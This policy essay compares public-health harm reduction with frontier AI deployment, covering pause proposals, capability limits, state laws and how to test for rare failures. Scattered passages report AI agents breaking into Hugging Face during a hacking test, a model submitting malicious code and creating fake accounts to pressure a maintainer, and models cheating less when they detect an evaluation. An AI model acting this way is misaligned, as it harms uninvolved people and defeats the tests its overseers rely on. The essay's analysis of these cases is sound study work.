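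This is an abstinence standard, but it covers only AI far more capable than people, and the evidence would have to convince scientists in general rather than one company's staff. Like the 1988 syringe ban, it sets a condition that someone must be able to meet. Researchers could gather some of the evidence from weaker models, which the signatories did not ask to prohibit, though the results may not apply to stronger ones.

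The main argument for waiting is that some possible failures would be irreversible. A company can withdraw a faulty product and compensate its customers, but not if the product has taken over the systems people would use to stop it. Small risks also add up. If each new generation of models has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster in 20 generations is about 18 per cent.

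If a year's delay means losing one year of AI's benefits, and a disaster would mean losing a thousand years of them, then the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Some of the harms of delay are irreversible too, because nobody can compensate a patient who dies during a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

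Deaths during a pause add to the harm of each year of waiting, but that harm would have to be very great to outweigh even a small reduction in an irreversible risk. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that waiting reduces the risk at all, since a careless developer could take the lead in the meantime.

Another argument is that tolerating an unsafe practice makes it normal. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives developers a reason to loosen them again. Each change can look reasonable compared with the one before, so a company may never have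 to defend the total change.

The record of 2026 only partly supports this. Anthropic dropped its promises to pause and later raised its estimate of the risk without stopping, but in the autumn OpenAI stopped some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model. An abstinence standard is at least easy to check, because a company has either trained a model or it hasn't. A company that promises to keep risk "low" can later redefine "low".

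### The case against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety also organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build such systems first while warning that they could escape human control. They also accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

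The signatories include Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include people who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement asks people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Someone could support that while favouring rapid development by everyone else, so the statement is not a call for a pause.

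Some signatories did want Anthropic to stop. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on the company to end its work on recursive self-improvement immediately and push for binding laws that would make its competitors do the same. The institute also quotes Anthropic's share sale filing, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI.

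Anthropic generally answers its safety critics by saying that it can do more good by taking part. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. A company with a good safety practice attracts recruits who care about it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

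The charge of hypocrisy does not settle whether Anthropic should stop. A company can consistently warn about a technology and build it if the technology would arrive anyway, and less safely without that company. Anthropic's defence therefore depends heavily on what would happen if it stopped.

### Would it happen anyway?

An unsigned online post, *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, makes the argument from outside the companies. The author disapproves of recursive self-improvement but works on securing AI systems, and compares that security work with syringe exchange in Philadelphia in the early 1990s. Members of the AIDS activist group Act Up gave out sterile needles at a long-established drug corner there and founded the organisation Prevention Point. Police arrested many people before a legal battle won the city an exemption. The author expects companies to pursue recursive self-improvement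 whether or not anyone approves, and would prefer that they do it securely.

The volunteers in Philadelphia were predicting other people's behaviour. If they had gone home, drug users would still have injected, with dirtier needles. The post also predicts what others will do, although better security might make a company more willing to go ahead. But a company that builds the model is also predicting its own behaviour, which it can change.

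A closer comparison for the company would be a heroin dealer who includes a sterile syringe with every sale. The syringes do some good, but they do not justify the sales. The dealer can reply that the customer would otherwise buy from someone else. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, and the dealer profits if people believe it.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) applies a similar test to the heads of AI companies. Its writer, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement. He says these leaders justify their work by claiming that they cannot stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure what the right choice is in that position, but he thinks anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change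 the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As a rough estimate from these figures, a competitor would probably reach the leading company's level within months if only that company stopped, and a Chinese company might reach it within a year if every American company stopped.

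These estimates may be too short, because followers copy the leader's methods and feel pressure to keep up. If a leading developer speeds up the whole field, as Amodei says, then one that stopped should slow the field down, but it would not prevent the technology from arriving.

The prediction can also be true only because companies act on it. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model, and each would stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, so all five continue. Competition of this kind seems to influence real companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His account supports the prediction that companies will continue, but also suggests that a rule binding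 all of them could change the result.

A rule that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese ones. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. By contrast, Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that developers need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they believe the United States will probably need an agreement with China whatever it does at home.

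They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Failed talks would shrink the American lead. For example, four months of them would cut a nine-month lead to five. Nobody has tested whether China would accept such a deal. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit.

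Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. The first reason is a prediction about what others will do. The second rests partly on his belief that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, which he could hold even if every competitor stopped. To that extent he is recommending AI development itself, which goes beyond harm reduction.

His claim about a race to the top also weakens the prediction somewhat. If competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, they are responding to its example. They would be less likely to copy a halt, because a halt costs revenue while a good safety practice can attract staff. But Anthropic can't assume that competitors would stop following its example as soon as doing so became expensive.

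### Capability limits and perplexity

In their proposal of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, accept that a rule has to bind everyone. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. To go beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

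This proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the proof concerns its safeguards rather than the model's goals, so the proposal is closer to a containment requirement than to an abstinence standard. In one respect it is stricter than a demand for verified alignment, because a company that could prove its model's alignment might still have to wait. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

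Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity in an essay on 22 November. Early in its development, during pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gives the correct fragments probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

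perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data.

According to OpenAI figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models were starting to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability typically given to the correct fragment rose only from about 37 to about 47 per cent. A limit on the loss would therefore have to be very precise, since an error of 0.02 would be nearly a tenth of the gap between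 those two figures.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's scores on 4 December and explained why he thought the measure was inadequate. Each company tests its models on its own code, so the results are not comparable. A single model might score 0.69 on one company's repetitive code and 0.80 on another's more unusual code. That difference would be almost half the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

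Kaplan's other criticism, which is harder to address, is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before developers use reinforcement learning to make it more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". The July attack gives some reason to take this concern seriously, since the agents were trying to get a passing score.

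Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would bind, and the index is Anthropic's own. But his example does not depend on the exact scores. If two models can have the same loss and clearly different abilities, a company could stay under the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Tobacco companies found a similar gap between a machine's tar reading and what smokers inhaled. A common set of test documents would make the loss scores comparable, but to close the gap between loss and ability, the companies would also have to agree on tests of the finished model. Kaplan also discusses placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

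Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point," but so far the companies have not agreed on one.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for an agreement. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time.

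Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length, although they suspect their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because other research continues. Engineers can spend November and December improving their methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

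They expect more from waiting periods, such as Anthropic's experiment with keeping a new model out of capability research for the first 14 days. Amodei suggests that a law could start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
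| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer waiting period rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. The forecasters favour a pause, so they are not neutral about weaker measures. Still, their explanation of the difference is plausible. A waiting period recurs with each new model and slows the research that produces the next one, whereas a late start happens only once.

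The forecast covers only how soon capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent harm even if the next model arrives on schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met its standard, as with OpenAI's restart in October.

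### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than voluntary promises, but mainly by requiring disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
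| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of the three laws requires developers to prove that a model is aligned before releasing it. A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and manages severe risks. California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, but not to get the state's approval first. Developers have to disclose their plans and report what went wrong, and the state can collect a fine only if it proves a violation.

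This arrangement makes the company's own promises more important. Once they are public, officials and journalists can compare them with what the company does, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois will do so too. But a company that makes few commitments gives them little to check. Anthropic's revision of its policy in February shows that a developer can also change its commitments when they become inconvenient.

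The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than the average daily revenue of even the smallest company it covers. California can also seek up to $1 million per violation. Fines of this size may persuade a company to file a report on time, but they would hardly affect its decision whether to release a model worth billions.

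Reporting deadlines also depend on the company knowing that something has happened. In July, OpenAI took several days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. Once it knew, officials would have heard sooner under a 72-hour rule than under a 15-day rule, but neither rule could have stopped the attack. Reports still help regulators count failures that only the company would otherwise know about.

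### Who has to prove what

Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The bill would have let the government block the release or use of a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model.

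Anthropic took the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks a developer has to plan for. The draft bill used them to determine when the government could step in. A high threshold in a planning rule lets developers leave smaller risks out of their plans, but in a blocking rule it prevents the government from acting on those risks. The attack on Hugging Face exposed five customer datasets, far below either threshold.

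"Imminent" may be the harder condition to meet. A model with hidden goals gives little warning, so the clearest evidence of danger might appear only after the damage had begun. While nobody can verify alignment, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a one in five chance of escaping and causing a disaster, but cannot say when. The Commerce Department would probably lose in court, and the company could release the model. If the company instead had to prove the model safe, it would lose and could not release it.

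Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in comments reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

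Zvi Mowshowitz replied that workplaces and chemicals pose ordinary dangers, which officials can weigh against benefits, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He wants the government to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He says it has already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, though without a proper procedure and with some damage to relations with American allies. Both men reasonably worry about abuse, since an official who can stop any model at once can also threaten a company for political reasons. A formal power to block a model immediately, followed by a quick court hearing, would address much of Cimino's concern, and the developer would still bear the risk of delay.

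Independent evaluators would have supplied most of the government's evidence, and they would have had to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Under the draft, they would have registered with the Commerce Department but would not have needed a licence. Developers could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

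The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Cimino said that Anthropic supports overriding state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that it would reword the provision to leave the states a larger role. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, judged Anthropic's draft weaker because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block models.

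The draft counts against Anthropic by Soares's test. A company that says competition forces it to continue should want a law strong enough to restrain its competitors and itself. Amodei's proposals of 30 November come closer to such a law. He would require a risk assessment that covers alignment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check each company's safeguards. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could block training and internal use as well as public release.

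These proposals would cover the tests and internal uses that a rule about public release would miss. They call for an assessment of alignment rather than proof. Lifland and his colleagues support the power to block models, but they expect contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. An agency with this power would have to decide how large a chance of disaster to accept, which companies now mostly decide for themselves.

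## Where the comparison with public health holds and where it fails

The table compares the five public-health cases with the four AI cases.

| Case | What people tried to contain | Who bore the harm | Who produced the evidence | What changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone | Overdose, crime and illness linked to heroin | Patients, and others who took their doses | Doctors and university researchers | Early clinic results; in 2020, the pandemic |
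| Syringe exchange | HIV from shared syringes | People who inject drugs | University researchers, at first with private money | Tests on returned syringes in Connecticut; an outbreak in Indiana |
| Naloxone | Deaths from overdose | People who use opioids | Economists and health researchers | The laws came before most studies of them |
| British Columbia and Oregon | Deaths from street drugs; the harm of arrest | Drug users, and others who took diverted tablets | Researchers using health records | The pandemic; later, complaints about public drug use |
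| Low-tar cigarettes and e-cigarettes | Toxins in smoke | Smokers, and teenagers who took up vaping | Manufacturers, then independent researchers | Lung cancer deaths that did not fall; trials of quitting |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and internal models | A model that might have bad goals | Outsiders during tests; potentially everyone | Mostly Anthropic, with some government tests | Accidents during tests |
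| OpenAI's July 2026 failure | Agents in a hacking test | Hugging Face and other outsiders | OpenAI, and METR by invitation | The break-in, and a new model's hacking ability |
| Developers' response to containment | Models that developers do not trust | Potentially everyone | Theorists; nobody has measured the effect | Nothing so far |
| Rules proposed and passed by 2026 | Severe accidents and misuse | Potentially everyone | Mostly developers | Worry about future harm, without a deciding study |

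The timing of public health policy often had little to do with good evidence. Hong Kong expanded methadone before the results of its own trial were out, and the United States kept its ban on funding syringes after its health secretary had accepted that needle exchanges worked. Governments may be no quicker to act on good research about AI.

Comparing AI deployment to public health can itself influence the conclusion. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, cites an experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health policies than those who read about a "beast", although most people in both groups still preferred law and order. A comparison with drug use suggests that AI deployment will continue whatever anyone does. Participants in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of reasoning about AI governance, already treated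 AI adoption as under way and hard to stop. That may be true of AI in general, but a handful of companies decide whether to train and use the most advanced models.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of its conclusions is that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself informative. Where the comparison with syringe exchange or methadone treatment fails, the reasons can be informative too.

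### The evidence that changed minds and its nearest AI counterpart

Randomised trials gave some of the clearest answers about methadone and e-cigarettes. AI researchers can run similar experiments with a closer comparison, because they can test identical copies of a model with and without a monitor, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. These experiments show what a safeguard does in a test, but not whether contained deployment leads to less harm than waiting. Nobody has run a trial that randomly assigns companies to deploy or wait.

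Public health's proxy measures have many counterparts in AI, including test scores, sandbox escapes and monitoring alarms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes from medicine the rule that a proxy supports a claim about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population that matters. New Haven's researchers had a model linking virus traces in syringes to infections in people, but nobody has a comparable model linking the rate of sandbox escapes in tests to the chance of a catastrophe.

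The test prompts may also differ from the requests a model receives in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the users were probably not attacking anything, though, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

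Natural experiments are much harder to find for AI than in public health. Economists could compare states that changed their naloxone laws at different times because people in each state mostly lived under their own state's rules. California's AI law took effect a year before New York's, but a developer usually sells the same model in both states, so New York is a poor comparison group. The nearest alternative would be to compare companies, but there are too few leading developers.

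The comparison holds best for the way visible disasters change policy. The attack on Hugging Face changed OpenAI's practice much as Scott County's HIV outbreak changed Indiana's law. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also changed its practice after Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing about two months after disclosing the incident. But AI developers had to rely on measures with a much shorter record than Indiana's remedy, which researchers had studied for more than twenty years.

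### Harms people can count and harms that happen once

A health department can learn from repeated harm. If a needle exchange opens and infections fall from 40 a year to 25, officials have some evidence that it works. If infections rise, they can change the programme. They can't learn this way from a disaster that ends their ability to respond the first time it happens.

Trials without a failure do provide some evidence about a rare event. If each trial has a chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution to

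(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The surgical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to anyone who might call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. To show that an AI model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

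The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a reliability target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). That is feasible for a system with one narrow job, but a general-purpose AI model has a much wider range of uses, which makes it harder to define a representative test.

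Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

One well-known set of harmful prompts has 520 items, enough to detect a common fault, but a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would almost always pass. Kaur therefore argues that such tests have some value and that developers should say which failure rates their tests can rule out.

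The number of tests needed depends more on how rare failures are than on how bad a wrong release would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000. If releasing it with the higher failure rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily, then by Kaur's formula the regulator needs about 9,200 tests without a failure. If the release would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the number doubles. But if both failure rates were 100 times lower, the regulator would need about 100 times as many tests.

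These figures assume that the tests are independent. Testers often write many versions of the same question, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. With 25 versions of each question and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results, Kaur's correction raises the number of tests needed from three million to about ten million. If the correlation could be very strong, more clean tests may not help at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors then need other evidence to rule out the more worrying explanations for a clean record.

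Testing each step of a possible disaster separately could take less work, but it requires further assumptions. Suppose an escape takes three steps and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of completing each one. If one failed step ends the attempt, each attempt has a one in a million chance of success. If the agent keeps its progress and can try each step again, it will escape after about 300 tries on average. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the general point that a clean record limits an agent's risk over a long campaign only when combined with a model of the consequences of its failures.

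Even a small risk adds up if developers take it often enough. If each deployment has a 0.1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent deployments is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. If the failure were reversible, a regulator could expect about one accident in 1,000 deployments, investigate it and tighten the rules. If it is irreversible, there may be no chance to use the lesson. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each deployment would need a risk below about one in 100,000, and showing that would take some 300,000 clean trials.

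The 63 per cent figure depends on the deployments carrying independent risks. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a 0.1 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause the disaster for all of them. The total risk is 0.1 per cent, however many customers there are. Real deployments fall between these extremes, because they share a model but use it in different settings. A developer therefore has to estimate the total risk from all its planned deployments, since that total could be large even if each deployment's risk is small enough to approve.

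Aviation suggests a way to begin deployment with limited evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, while test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. Those tests can't support confidence in the whole lifetime, but they may be enough for a small fleet's first six months. If that period passes without a failure, the added experience supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. Clinics extended take-home methadone in a similar way. The aviation method works because regulators can still ground the other aircraft after even a terrible crash. An AI developer can use it only if the worst failure at each stage is also limited.

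Statistical caution can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an existing treatment kills 1 patient in 200, and a new one has caused no deaths in 300 patients. By the rule of three, the new treatment's death rate could be as high as 1 in 100, so a cautious hospital might keep using the more dangerous treatment. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such bounds can lead to bad decisions later, and they recommend using all the available information. For AI agents, that information now includes the break-ins of 2026, which give reason to expect a higher failure rate than a test with no failures would suggest.

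### Tests that the subject can recognise

An AI model may be able to recognise a test and respond to it, which HIV could not do when New Haven's laboratory tested syringes for the virus. In the other health cases, people could sometimes beat a test, as cigarette designers did with the smoking machine, but the thing being tested could not.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this by changing one line of a model's instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a test that tempted it to cheat. When the instructions began by saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative". But if the result holds up, an evaluator who saw only the runs with that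 line would have underestimated cheating in the others by a factor of about five.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which an earlier Claude model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Over the same period, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent.

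Models' ability to recognise tests makes the demand for three million trials even harder to meet. By the UK institute's measure, an early version of Mythos 5.2 suspected an alignment evaluation in all but 4 per cent of cases. If a developer could count only that 4 per cent, it would need 75 million trials to get three million useful ones. That may be too strict, because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally. But if a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises mostly measures the same strategy again.

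Better tests may therefore help more than additional tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team can draw out dangerous behaviour from nine in ten unsafe models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. One clean result from this team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The team has to measure its success rate by practising on a model it already knows is unsafe, and that rate will be too high if the new model is better at hiding what it can do.

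Developers can also use barriers that don't depend on what the model believes. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A locked network port works the same whether or not a model thinks it is in a test, though engineers still have to check that a capable model can't unlock it.

### People who did not choose the risk

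People who inject drugs take much of the risk themselves, and a clean syringe mainly protects the person who uses it. The people at risk from an AI agent may not know it exists. In the UK institute's most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part in the test.

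Drugs and smoking also put other people at risk, since diverted hydromorphone could reach teenagers and secondhand smoke harmed people who didn't smoke. The difference from AI is therefore one of degree. But officials could usually defend harm reduction on the grounds that it helped the person who had chosen to take drugs. Exposing bystanders to an AI model requires a different justification.

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose a standard for autonomous robots that would also suit other AI systems. They argue that perfect alignment is impossible, so developers should aim to make the remaining risk acceptable. The risk must be limited, and the decision to tolerate it must be publicly justified and open to later revision. The justification depends partly on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.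 A company's willingness to take a risk, or even a majority's, is therefore not enough.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it does not fully explain how to make that judgement. When a failure could harm the public, a public authority has a better claim than the developer to set the limit on acceptable risk. Neither can obtain everyone's consent, but voters can remove the officials responsible for the limit.

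### Companies that profit from the risk

AI developers earn more when people use their models more, unlike the health workers who gave out syringes, whose pay did not rise when people injected more often. Low-tar cigarettes are therefore a closer comparison than syringe exchange, because the companies that sold them profited from smoking. A developer's safety tests may still be accurate, but the developer benefits twice from optimistic evidence, because it can reassure customers and persuade a regulator to permit more use.

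Public reports often leave out what an outsider would need to check the evidence. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measurement of harmful behaviour that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were. In an older example, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

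This problem is easier to solve than the others. A developer can publish its full counts at little expense and announce before testing what result would stop a release. Independent bodies can keep some test questions secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them. Kaur recommends all of these measures, but has some connection to the testing business as a researcher at a security company's laboratory. Giving the tobacco companies' critics the same evidence the companies had was much harder, because the companies had hidden it for decades.

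### Long studies and short-lived models

Hong Kong's methadone trial followed its patients for three years, and heroin's effects did not change in that time. But Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within one year, so by the end of a three-year study of Mythos 5, few people would still have been using it. peralice published a finding that current models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, and four days later a new model appeared that did react to the test.

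Drugs can change quickly too, but fentanyl's arrival in Oregon and British Columbia disrupted studies of drug laws, whereas rapid change is normal for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace. Hatz similarly suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

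Speed also helps, because researchers can test an AI model thousands of times in a few days. peralice's experiment took a couple of days. Fast tests can track changes in a model's immediate behaviour but not slower effects, such as sabotage that appears only in a later model or a gradual loss of human skill. Somebody has to keep studying deployed models to detect those effects, even after the developers have moved on.

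A final proof of alignment may never arrive, so rapid change is not a sufficient reason to wait for one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that general guarantees of alignment are unavailable and that waiting for them could delay protections people already need. It also argues that several well-aligned agents can cause harm together. If so, society would need monitoring and limits even after developers had verified each model's alignment.

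### When harm reduction is the better choice

A fair decision compares deployment with what would happen without it. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) criticises policies that compare a real option with an ideal one, for example by listing a machine's faults without examining the people who would do the work instead. The same test applies to AI companies that compare their own careful deployment with a rival's reckless deployment and ignore the possibility that everyone could slow down.

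Let *H* be the expected harm if a developer uses a model for some purpose without safeguards. As in the naloxone calculation, containment cuts the harm per use by a fraction *e* and use grows by a fraction *g*, which leaves (1 + *g*)(1 − *e*)*H*. If the developer holds back instead, other companies may step in and cause some harm in its place. Let *r* be that harm as a share of *H*. Leaving aside the model's benefits, deployment reduces harm only if

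(1 + *g*)(1 − *e*) < *r*

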